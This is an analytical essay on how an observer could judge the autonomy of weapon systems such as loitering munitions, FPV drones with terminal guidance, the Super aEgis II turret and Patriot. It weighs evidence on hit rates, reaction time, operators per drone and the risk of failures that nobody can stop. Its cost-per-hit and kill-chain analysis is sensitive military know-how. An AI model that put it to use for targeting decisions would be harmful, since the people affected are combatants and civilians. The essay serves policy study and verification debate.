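People who build a system can use their access to its inner workings to score its autonomy, and Pittman reviews several ways to do this. Hrabia and colleagues (2015) scored six dimensions, including perception, learning and decision-making, and combined them into one number. Meakin (2021) counted the changes in the state of the system's environment, subtracted the number of supervisor interactions with the system, and divided the result by the number of changes. With fifty changes and ten interactions, the score is (50 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.8. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting the code of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, and rating both their potential impact and the oversight they are under.

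These methods all need the owner's cooperation. The scores that Pittman reviews require knowing the system's goals, its mission and what triggers its behaviour, and code inspection requires the code. The owner of an enemy drone will supply none of this. A system in the field may also be more or less autonomous than its designers stated. In 2024, Pittman therefore proposed estimating a system's level of autonomy from its observable actions alone.

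The method starts with a table of human behaviour. For a car, the table might include turning left, *T*ₗ, which it describes by the turn's velocity, duration and angle: *T*ₗ = {*T*ᵥ, *T*_d, *T*ₐ}. *H*ₐ stands for the human actions in the table and *O*ₐ for the actions that the observer's sensors record between time 0 and time *T*. The observer turns both into strings, with one symbol for each action. The level of autonomy *L* is then

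*L* ≡ ε(Σ*H*ₐ, Σ*O*ₐ)

where Σ collects the actions over the whole period and ε is the edit distance, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. The less the machine behaves like a human, the more autonomous it counts as. A score below 2 means level one, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 means level two, and so on up to level five for 5.0 to 5.9. Pittman borrows these five levels from a scale for self-driving cars.

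In an invented example, a human driver slows down, turns left, goes straight, turns right and halts, which the observer writes as SLGRH. An unknown vehicle slows down, turns right, goes straight, turns left and halts, or SRGLH. The algorithm checks that every observed action is in the human table and that the two sets of actions match, as they do here. Turning one string into the other takes two replacements, so the score is 2 and the vehicle is at level two or higher. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because watching a system cannot show the most it could do.

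But this vehicle only took a different route, which a human driver could also have done. The formula measures how unlike a human the machine behaves, not how independent it is of humans. A fully autonomous car that drives exactly like a person scores 0, so the observer learns only that it is at level one or higher. A human pilot who flies erratically because of a delayed radio link might score 4, and then even the minimum level is wrong. The algorithm also discards any action with no human equivalent, although such an action would be the best clue that no human is in control.

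Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework, without a field test, and concedes that it needs good sensor data and that an adversary could use deception to distort its results. It has a more basic problem with weapons, because observers who can see a weapon turn still can't see how its target was selected. A drone that dives on a truck may fly the same way whether a pilot or a program chose the truck.

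### Counting functions instead of levels

In a one-year survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) recorded whether each system had autonomous functions in any of five areas, rather than assigning it a level. The areas were mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other machines or people, and managing the system's own health, for example by detecting faults. As of April 2017, their dataset contained 381 systems that twelve countries had deployed or were developing. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and it was unclear whether the other 11 had weapons. Autonomy was most often used for mobility, in 277 systems.

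They found autonomous targeting functions in 154 systems, which divide up as follows.

| Use of the targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets for others from an unarmed system (one may be armed) | 24 |

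Most of the 49 systems that could attack without an operator's involvement protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in service, all made by Israel, could find, track and attack targets by themselves. The 31 uncertain cases matter most for monitoring a rival, because the researchers could not tell from open sources whether these weapons, nearly a quarter of the 130 armed systems in the table, needed a person's approval to fire.

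Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for at least three independent sources on each system, including industry guides, interviews and YouTube videos, and used a colour code to grade their reliability. Their figures still have limits. The researchers counted types of system, so a prototype counts as much as a gun installed on a hundred ships. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have required a separate study. The figures are also nine years old, from a time when the use of machine learning in target recognition was still experimental.

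Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, had coded weapons differently a year earlier. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that Roff took 284 deployed systems from the five largest arms exporters, answered about twenty yes-or-no questions on each, such as whether it could navigate or identify targets, and grouped the answers into three indices. Most "smart" weapons scored well on moving by themselves and identifying targets, but few if any could set goals or make plans. Others can check yes-or-no answers more easily than levels, but combining the answers into an index still requires deciding how much each one counts. The choice of exporters also excluded Israel, and therefore the Harpy.

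A newer dataset covers fewer weapons in more depth. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes the technology, development and use of 24 loitering munitions, using open sources such as manufacturers' brochures and defence ministries' press releases. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites the catalogue's accompanying report for at least 14 models whose specifications suggest that they can target individual people autonomously. Comparing this figure with SIPRI's four does not show that such weapons more than tripled in six years, because SIPRI counted weapons in service with a known autonomous mode, and a specification that suggests an ability is much weaker evidence.

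### One gun, three modes

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out a whole attack by itself, but prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that DODAAM responded by giving it three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first mode, the gun cannot fire until an operator enters a password and gives the order. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen this mode. A neighbour watching the turret through binoculars could not tell from its appearance which mode it was in.

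Several loitering munitions pose the same difficulty. The Harop, a later version of the Harpy, can either work fully autonomously or let an operator call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, reportedly with a human in the loop. The damage can't confirm this, because it would look the same if the Harop had been working autonomously.

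A rival might want to know how autonomously a weapon can operate, what setting its owner has chosen, or how much its crew really decides. The hardware is evidence only of what the weapon can do, and even that evidence is incomplete because software can change the weapon's abilities. DODAAM was reportedly working on a software update that would let the Super aEgis II tell friend from enemy by their uniforms. Such an update could change what every turret in service can do without altering its appearance. Even owners may find it hard to say when a weapon has changed enough to need a new assessment. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, complain that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not define the "substantial" update to an AI model that would require revalidation.

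### Wreckage, exercises, brochures and signals

Wreckage is good evidence of a weapon's components. Russia's Lancet loitering munition uses an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer module to track targets autonomously, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues' 2024 paper. Such a module shows that the weapon can run recognition software, but not which software its owner had loaded or which mode the crew had chosen. Similar modules are also common in civilian robots. A missing part can be more informative. If a munition has no receiver of any kind, no one can send it approval to strike after launch.

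Investigators have trouble establishing whether a weapon acted autonomously in a particular attack. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Autonomous Drones*, note that a 2021 United Nations report "suggested" that a drone had attacked targets in Libya without human supervision after activation. A firmer conclusion is difficult because people on the ground can see that a drone attacked but not whether a remote operator ordered it to. Governments and manufacturers could tell investigators, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that they were often vague about whether anyone had used autonomous modes in combat.

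Military exercises at least show that a weapon can do something once, in conditions its owner has chosen, but those conditions can make it look more capable than it is. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a finding that target recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose significantly in bad weather or clutter. An owner can also keep the most autonomous mode secret, or secretly use a remote pilot in a supposedly autonomous display. The ratio of people to machines is harder to fake. If only three people are operating fifty drones that fly together, nobody is steering each drone by hand.

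Brochures describe the options a customer can buy, and companies have reasons to exaggerate them. The Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg reported that its anti-ship missile had a close to zero probability of attacking a civilian ship by mistake, but outsiders have no practical way to check that figure. Companies also have reasons to play autonomy down, because it can make customers nervous, as it did DODAAM's.

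Radio signals are ambiguous too. Traffic between a drone and its base shows that a person might be able to intervene, but not that anybody does. Silence could mean that the drone is choosing its own targets, following a preset route, or being controlled by a pilot through a fibre-optic cable. An opponent can learn more by jamming the link. If the drone then continues to chase a moving vehicle, it must be steering itself, although a pilot may have picked the vehicle. If it stops, the opponent learns less, because the drone may still be capable of acting alone. Israel's Trophy, which protects vehicles from anti-tank missiles, can intercept a missile without human help, but published details suggest that on an unmanned vehicle it shuts down when it loses contact with its remote operator.

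Most of this evidence can show that a weapon has at least a certain degree of autonomy, but very little of it can show that the weapon has no more than that. A state that limits its weapons' autonomy will therefore struggle to prove it, which makes it harder for a rival to decide what to build and for anyone to verify a treaty.

### Approval without much control

An operator's approval may also provide less control than it appears to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2024 that "human-in-the-loop" was coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. They added in a 2025 paper that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when short of time or unsure of their authority to object. A weapon that needs this kind of approval is officially at level five on the 1978 scale, but in practice it may be closer to level six,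 where the operator has only a veto.

The number of approvals does not indicate whether an officer is checking the software's recommendations. If the officer accepts a hundred out of a hundred, the software may be excellent or the officer may not be looking. The weapon's owner could find out by inserting a few false targets that a careful officer should refuse and counting how many are approved, but a rival cannot run this test. The human-intervention rate does not help either, because it includes every mandatory checkpoint, whether or not the person there thinks about the decision.

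People do not always follow the machine, though. On 3 July 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed that it was a warplane descending towards them, and they shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. They had real control and used it disastrously, but the system's level of autonomy would have been the same if they had believed its data and held their fire. A level of autonomy therefore does not measure how well people use the control they have.

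### Classifying weapons by their use of machine learning

In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues wanted experts to agree on levels of autonomy and on which levels should require regulation. Their 2025 proposal relies on two criteria instead. They argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" and "fully autonomous" do not reflect how weapons behave, since a loitering munition may switch between modes during its mission and a program that only advises commanders can still shape lethal decisions. A military system would need extra oversight if it met both criteria:

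1. It cannot function without machine learning or similar AI methods, and these bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, changing after deployment or failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. At least one capability that requires these methods contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with some degree of autonomy and with or without human oversight.

The proposal's results differ sharply from a ranking by human control. The Harpy, at the top of such a ranking, is not covered because it tracks radar signals simply and predictably. Phalanx is probably not covered either, since it identifies targets by their speed and course. A small piloted drone is probably covered if a neural network guides its final dive, even though a person chose the target. Lavender, an Israeli system that helps to identify suspected militants, is probably covered too, although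 it fires nothing.

This handles some of the observer's problems well. The owner of a Super aEgis II could not escape the criteria by switching to the mode that needs a password, and an officer's hasty approvals would not change whether the system met them. Regulators would not have to establish how much control a person really had before deciding that a system needed scrutiny.

But the proposal is less "behaviour-based" than its supporters suggest. The first criterion mostly concerns how engineers built the system, and an outsider who watches a drone follow a truck may be unable to tell a neural network from older tracking software. A manufacturer could also argue that machine learning is not "necessary" if the drone has a cruder backup. People who object to any machine choosing whom to kill, whatever its software, will find it strange that the proposal excludes the Harpy. Simmons-Edler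 and colleagues reply that earlier rules already cover older weapons of this kind.

The criteria also give only a yes-or-no answer, so they cannot show that one drone is more autonomous than another or help estimate what a state gains from more autonomy. As more weapons come to depend on machine learning, most will meet the criteria, which will then distinguish less and less between rivals' arsenals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that each government use its own personnel to validate its systems to shared standards. This would protect military secrets, but a rival would have to take the results on trust.

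## What military advantage does each step up in autonomy bring?

More autonomy might let a weapon work without a radio link, react faster than a person, need fewer operators and keep soldiers out of danger. These advantages arise at different steps of the scale, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The best evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns a modest step, adding terminal guidance to piloted drones.

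### Working without a radio link

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone needs to send a control signal and receive a video signal, and a jammer disrupts both with radio noise. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. A hand-flown drone therefore tends to lose its link near the target, when steering matters most. Hills and tall buildings have a similar effect because they block the operator's line of sight to a drone that descends behind them.

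Terminal guidance lets the pilot choose the target from outside a jammer's range. The pilot puts a cursor on a truck and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a Ukrainian company's module that does this for the last 400 to 500 metres. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, had extended the range of its version to 2,000 metres by summer 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

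The newspaper also describes an attack on a suspected Russian drone team in a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its crew locked it on to the building from high above, and it hit the wall despite losing its signal on the way down. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

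Terminal guidance automates only the final dive, so the choice of target stays at level one on the 1978 scale and the pilot still needs a link for most of the flight. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that crews still flew the drones by hand until the last part of the flight. A jammer on the route can bring a drone down before its pilot has seen anything to lock on to, so RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, goes too far in calling AI-guided drones immune to jamming, at least for this type. Some modules reduce the risk of jamming on the route with a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed zone.

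Autonomy is only one remedy for jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so a pilot can steer them all the way to the target. The cable can snag, though, and it roughly doubles the price of a drone with a ten-kilometre range. Other weapons depend on different links, such as satellite connections. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (October 2026) reported that trouble with Starlink was endangering Ukraine's gains against Russia's faster drones.

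### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) has the most careful figures for hand-flown drones. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team and recorded the outcomes of its sorties. The Christian Science Monitor carried an estimate that a Ukrainian official had given to Reuters in 2024. Most figures for drones with terminal guidance come from people who make or use the software. Some of them spoke to CSIS, and others appear in a *Forbes* report summarized by Euromaidan Press (2025). DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, took its figure for Schmidt's drones from the New York Times investigation.

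| Drones | Hit rate | Who supplied the figure | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown, one team | 43% of sorties flown; 20–30% including missions the team had to decline | Jajcay, from a personal record | Advises NATO armies against buying them |
| Hand-flown, most units | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | Ukrainian official, in The Christian Science Monitor | Speaks for one side in the war |
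| Hand-flown, small and cheap | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, interviewed by CSIS | May want better equipment |
| With autonomous guidance | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees of CSIS | Some sell the software |
| With autonomous guidance | 80% | Developers, in Euromaidan Press | Sell the software |
| Schmidt's AI drones | Over 70% | DroneXL, second-hand | Depends on the original count |

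The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the success rate without guidance at 10 to 20% and concludes that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but this is right only for the top of that range. From 10%, the improvement would be at least sevenfold. From the 30 to 50% that skilled pilots achieve, it would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the software's benefit therefore comes from substituting for skill. This also helps to explain why Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control, and why a drone commander quoted by Euromaidan Press reported mixed results.

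The sources may define a hit differently. Jajcay counted a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. The interviewees who gave CSIS the higher figures expected a drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it would probably hit a tank but not necessarily the weak point in its armour.

Jajcay's record allows a rough check. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties, and 43% hit their targets. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have been 62%. Saving the sorties lost to friendly jamming and to interference from other drones, about 3% each, would raise it to around 68%. The real effect of guidance could be larger, since it also prevents some pilots' mistakes, or smaller, since it cannot rescue a drone jammed far from its target. It also cannot fix faulty explosives, and in about a tenth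 of sorties the drone hit its target without going off. Still, 70% looks believable for a good team, and 80% rather optimistic.

A proper trial would give crews identical drones, switch the guidance on or off at random, and fly the drones against the same jammers. No such trial seems to be public. The field figures come from different units, months and targets, and crews may save their best drones for the attacks most likely to succeed.

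There is less evidence about Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. No comparable hit rate for Russian drones with terminal guidance appears to be public, so it is unclear which side gains more from the same step in autonomy.

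### What cheapness and numbers do by themselves

Much of what drones have achieved in Ukraine owes little to autonomy. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million built that year. According to The New York Times, drones under full human control were still far more common than semi-autonomous ones at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds. But NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules by then.

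Prices help separate the two effects. Jajcay put the materiel for one FPV sortie at about $500, so with a 43% hit rate each hit cost about $1,160. A guidance module costs up to about $100. At $100, a module that raised the hit rate to 62% would cut the cost per hit to about $970. For a crew that hits only 15% of the time, the cost per hit would fall from about $3,300 to $800 if guidance really raised the rate to 75%. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, which for Jajcay's team means from 43% to about 52%. These savings come from autonomy, but they matter so much in Ukraine because a cheap module can go on a cheap drone.

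A hit can also be worth less than it appears. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. The team delivered a precision strike that no other weapon could have made in fewer than 10% of missions. Better guidance would not have changed this, since commanders chose the missions. Factors other than price also matter. The US Marine Corps chose two loitering munitions that cost far more than ordinary FPVs, partly because of how and where its units expect to fight (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

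Long-range drones can make up for a poor hit rate with numbers. A hundred drones with a 10% hit rate can be expected to score as many hits as fifty with a 20% rate. Ukrainian officers interviewed by the British institute RUSI estimated that around 10% of drones reach their targets in attacks on well-defended sites, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Even so, Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's one-way drones caused Russia severe harm between June 2022 and January 2025.

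Russia launches Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure in large raids. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* put the December hit rate at 17% of all drones launched, or 28% excluding decoys. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, attributed rising hit rates to the size of the raids, which saturate air defences. The institute's figures don't fit this explanation very well. In raids of 100 to 200 drones a day, 40 to 50% got through, but only 5% did in some of the largest and deepest raids. Larger raids may have contained more decoys or flown past more defences, so the comparison doesn't refute the saturation explanation, but it shows how hard it is to attribute a change in hit rate to any one cause, including better software.

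### Reacting faster

Terminal guidance lets a drone react somewhat faster. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck was. Software on board the drone tracks the truck without that delay.

A larger gain comes when the weapon no longer needs approval to fire, which on the 1978 scale is the step from level five to level six or seven. Suppose a ship detects a missile six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has twenty seconds. If an officer takes ten of them to approve the shot, the gun has half as long to fire and the missile is three kilometres closer. This is why navies accepted automatic guns such as Phalanx decades ago. Ukraine now has more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv for use against jet-powered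 drones, according to an air force reserve officer and defence industry expert in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

The same ten seconds would matter much less in an ordinary drone attack. Jajcay's sorties took about fifteen minutes from the request to the strike, even in good conditions, so skipping the approval would have saved about 1% of the time. A mortar crew could fire in under five minutes with no autonomy. Removing the human decision makes an attack much faster only when that decision is a large part of the delay.

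Seconds also matter in air combat. In August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights at the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and the organizers did not publish who won. These tests are good evidence that software can fly close-range manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a battle where the main task is finding the enemy first.

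### Fewer operators per weapon

Research on robots offers a formula for how many vehicles one person can run, called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. The other quantity is the effort of each intervention, usually measured as time:

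vehicles per operator = (neglect time ÷ intervention time) + 1

If a drone can fly by itself for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention (its intervention time), one operator can run (9 ÷ 1) + 1 = 10 drones. While the operator attends to one drone, the other nine fly by themselves. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero, so an operator can run only one. Either doubling the neglect time to eighteen minutes or halving the intervention time to thirty seconds raises the number of drones from 10 to 19.

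The skills on the Air Force's scale, such as coping with faults and finding a new route, lengthen neglect time. Permission to attack affects the other term in the formula, the time an officer spends on each drone. If drones can fly alone for twenty minutes and an officer needs two minutes to check each target, one officer can handle 11 drones. If each check takes five seconds, the formula gives 241. An army short of people therefore has a strong reason to make approval quick, whether or not it formally drops the requirement.

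In practice, one operator can handle fewer robots than the formula predicts. If ten drones reach their targets together, the last may have to wait while the operator deals with the other nine. More robots also give the operator more to remember, which makes each intervention longer. Olsen and Goodrich add that designers can lengthen neglect time in useless ways, for example by making a robot slower, or can offset the gain by requiring very elaborate instructions. Ukraine's long-range strikes have a somewhat similar problem with elaborate instructions. CSIS reports that a route usually contains more than 1,000 waypoints, and one operator receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. The drone may fly much of the way unaided, but only after analysts and intelligence officers have done a lot of work.

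In a user study, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (*Fan-Out Revisited*, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can run. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If the operator of the nine-minute drone nervously checks it after four minutes, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5, even though the drone is equally capable.

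The most impressive field trial, reported in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), took place at Fort Campbell, an American army base, in November 2021 as part of a DARPA programme. Two trained commanders worked in separate shifts, each directing the swarm alone through a virtual-reality headset. They ordered groups of small drones and ground robots to do tasks such as surveying a building, and the robots found their own way. The commanders completed their missions, and an algorithm that estimated their workload from physiological and other measurements classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates.

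The trial supports the claim that one person can direct about a hundred robots, whereas a single FPV drone in Ukraine needs a crew of three to six. But the trial used printed tags, which the robots could easily recognize, in place of enemies and civilians. The robots "disabled" them over Bluetooth, and the set-up assumed that the commander had a reliable data link. The trial did not test whether one person could judge a hundred real targets. The people who ran the study had also helped to build the swarm. In Ukraine, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms and no drones that truly planned an attack together.

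So far, autonomy has eased Ukraine's manpower needs by making operators faster to train. A basic course for drone pilots lasts about five weeks, according to Jajcay, who doubted that it was enough. CSIS's interviewees said that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day. This makes it easier for an army to find operators, but it does not increase the number of drones each one controls.

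### Fewer soldiers in danger

An army can in principle move its soldiers away from the fighting without any autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS describes this as the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all the machines remotely. Most of the advantage of moving soldiers away from the fighting therefore comes at the bottom of the scale, when an army replaces a crewed vehicle with a remotely piloted one.

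Remote control still leaves the pilots in some danger. The Australian Army Research Centre writes of lethal effects "at no risk to the operator", but the attack at Borysivka targeted a drone team. Jajcay's operators were often up to ten kilometres from their drones, close enough for the enemy to hit them. More autonomy could let crews work from further back, or let fewer people launch the same number of weapons. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says a strike at 20 kilometres would have been impossible without the guidance software. That is good evidence that the software extends range, but nobody seems to have published casualty figures for crews with and without it.

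For Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia, the advantage would be considerable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that it would also help aggressors, because leaders who expect few deaths on their own side take less political risk in starting a war. The argument is plausible, but it applies nearly as well to remotely piloted weapons and does not show how much each further step of autonomy would add.

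### Letting the weapon choose its target

The next step after terminal guidance would be a drone that finds and selects its own target. It would need no link to its operator after launch, so it could hunt for trucks far behind the front, and one crew could release many at once. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects such targeting mainly where training data are plentiful and civilians are easy to tell apart from targets, as in attacks on air defences.

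The American-made Hornet may be an early case. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can select its own target once it is in Russian-held territory (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). France 24 journalists examined thirteen strike videos, nine of which showed attacks more than 80 kilometres beyond the front line. Axe (2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*) reports that medium-range drones with AI targeting began striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, and thinks they may prove decisive.

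These attacks are a serious military development, but they are weak evidence for the value of autonomous target selection. Ukraine gained longer-range drones, a large supply of drones and AI guidance at about the same time. Units also publish videos of successes more readily than of failures, and the videos don't show who or what chose the targets. Hit rates for the same drone with and without human target selection would resolve much of this uncertainty, but none seem to be available.

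People close to the technology are mostly cautious about how autonomous it is. In December 2025 The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission, and a Ukrainian captain compared full autonomy to the top of the Empire State Building, with today's engineers on the first floor. In September 2026 the Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. That month the defence publisher Janes relayed a Russian security source's claim, made to the state agency Tass, that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia follow pre-programmed routes, while some of those sent against high-value targets remain under active control. The source is not neutral, but if the claim is right, Ukraine still accepts the drawbacks of a radio link for some of its most important targets.

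## Why might the gains shrink at high levels of autonomy?

Ukraine reportedly keeps some drones under active control when they attack high-value targets. This fits a common argument that autonomy has diminishing returns, with each further step adding less military advantage than the one before. On this view, early steps, such as letting software finish a dive, bring most of the benefit. The last step, after which nobody approves the attack, would add little or even make the weapon less useful. Several mechanisms could have this effect, and some have much better evidence than others.

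### Other delays take over

Suppose an attack takes 120 seconds from the moment a drone's camera picks up a truck until the explosion. An officer needs 30 seconds to approve it, and identifying the truck, flying to it and diving take the other 90. If a clearer display lets the officer decide in 3 seconds, the attack takes 93 seconds, or 22.5% less. Removing the officer then saves another 3 seconds, or 3.2% of the 93. This moves the drone from level five on the 1978 scale to level seven or higher, but saves only a ninth as much time as the better display, which left the drone at level five.

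If approval takes *a* seconds and everything else takes *r* seconds, removing approval saves at most *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*) of the total time. Computer engineers call a version of this rule Amdahl's law. The limit here is 25%, and the better display already provides nine-tenths of that saving.

A delay of a few seconds also matters much less against slow targets than against missiles. A soldier running at 5 metres a second covers 15 metres during a 3-second approval. This is partly why Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers the military usefulness of fully autonomous weapons against people questionable at best.

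The arithmetic is correct if the other steps still take 90 seconds, but they might take only 9 if drones were already circling nearby and software identified trucks almost instantly. The 3-second approval would then take up a quarter of a 12-second attack. Automating the rest of the kill chain therefore makes human approval a larger share of the total time, and an army that has done so may be more tempted to automate approval than it was at the start.

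### Mistakes cost more when nobody can stop them

Scharre's paper compares weapons by their "damage potential", which is how much harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the time until somebody intervenes.

The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has picked, while the Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both used the same seeker and software, and the software began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, each weapon could hit at most one friendly radar, but the Harpy would have much more time and space in which to find it. A reusable drone with the same seeker and software and several missiles could do more harm. If an operator had to approve each shot, the operator could stop after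 the first mistake. Without an operator, the drone might continue until it ran out of missiles.

Copies of the same software also tend to fail in the same way. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but a whole fleet of drones might. Even a low error rate can add up. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of attacking a friendly unit would make about a hundred such attacks in a million encounters.

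An army could weigh these mistakes against the time it saves. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and an officer who spends 3 seconds on each rejects 8 of the 10. Removing the officer cuts each attack from 93 seconds to 90, so the army can make about 33 more attacks in the same time, but at least 8 more of its attacks will hit the wrong thing. This may be acceptable if the wrong targets are burnt-out trucks, but not if they are friendly aircraft.

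The officer with 3 seconds to decide might also catch only one mistake in ten. Removing that officer would do little further harm, because most of the protection was lost when approval became so quick. The harm from losing oversight may therefore not occur at the same step where the weapon's official level changes.

A person can sometimes catch a targeting mistake seconds before impact. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field with three seconds left. This is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often people catch mistakes this late.

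### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon involve Patriot, the American air-defence system. Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) describes the failures in *Patriot Wars*. A psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, he had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of them.

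On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A separate electronic system should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery was in its semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot.

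Units then kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's explanation, the interceptor switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot died. Scharre reports that Army investigators were still unsure why the interceptor had homed in on that aircraft.

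These were two of only eleven Patriot engagements in the invasion, or 18%. They were a very small share of the opportunities for error, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past sixty Patriot batteries, which may have given the batteries millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A pilot who has to fly past a battery would care most about the error rate per opportunity, but a commander deciding whether to let the battery fire has reason to worry about the rate per engagement.

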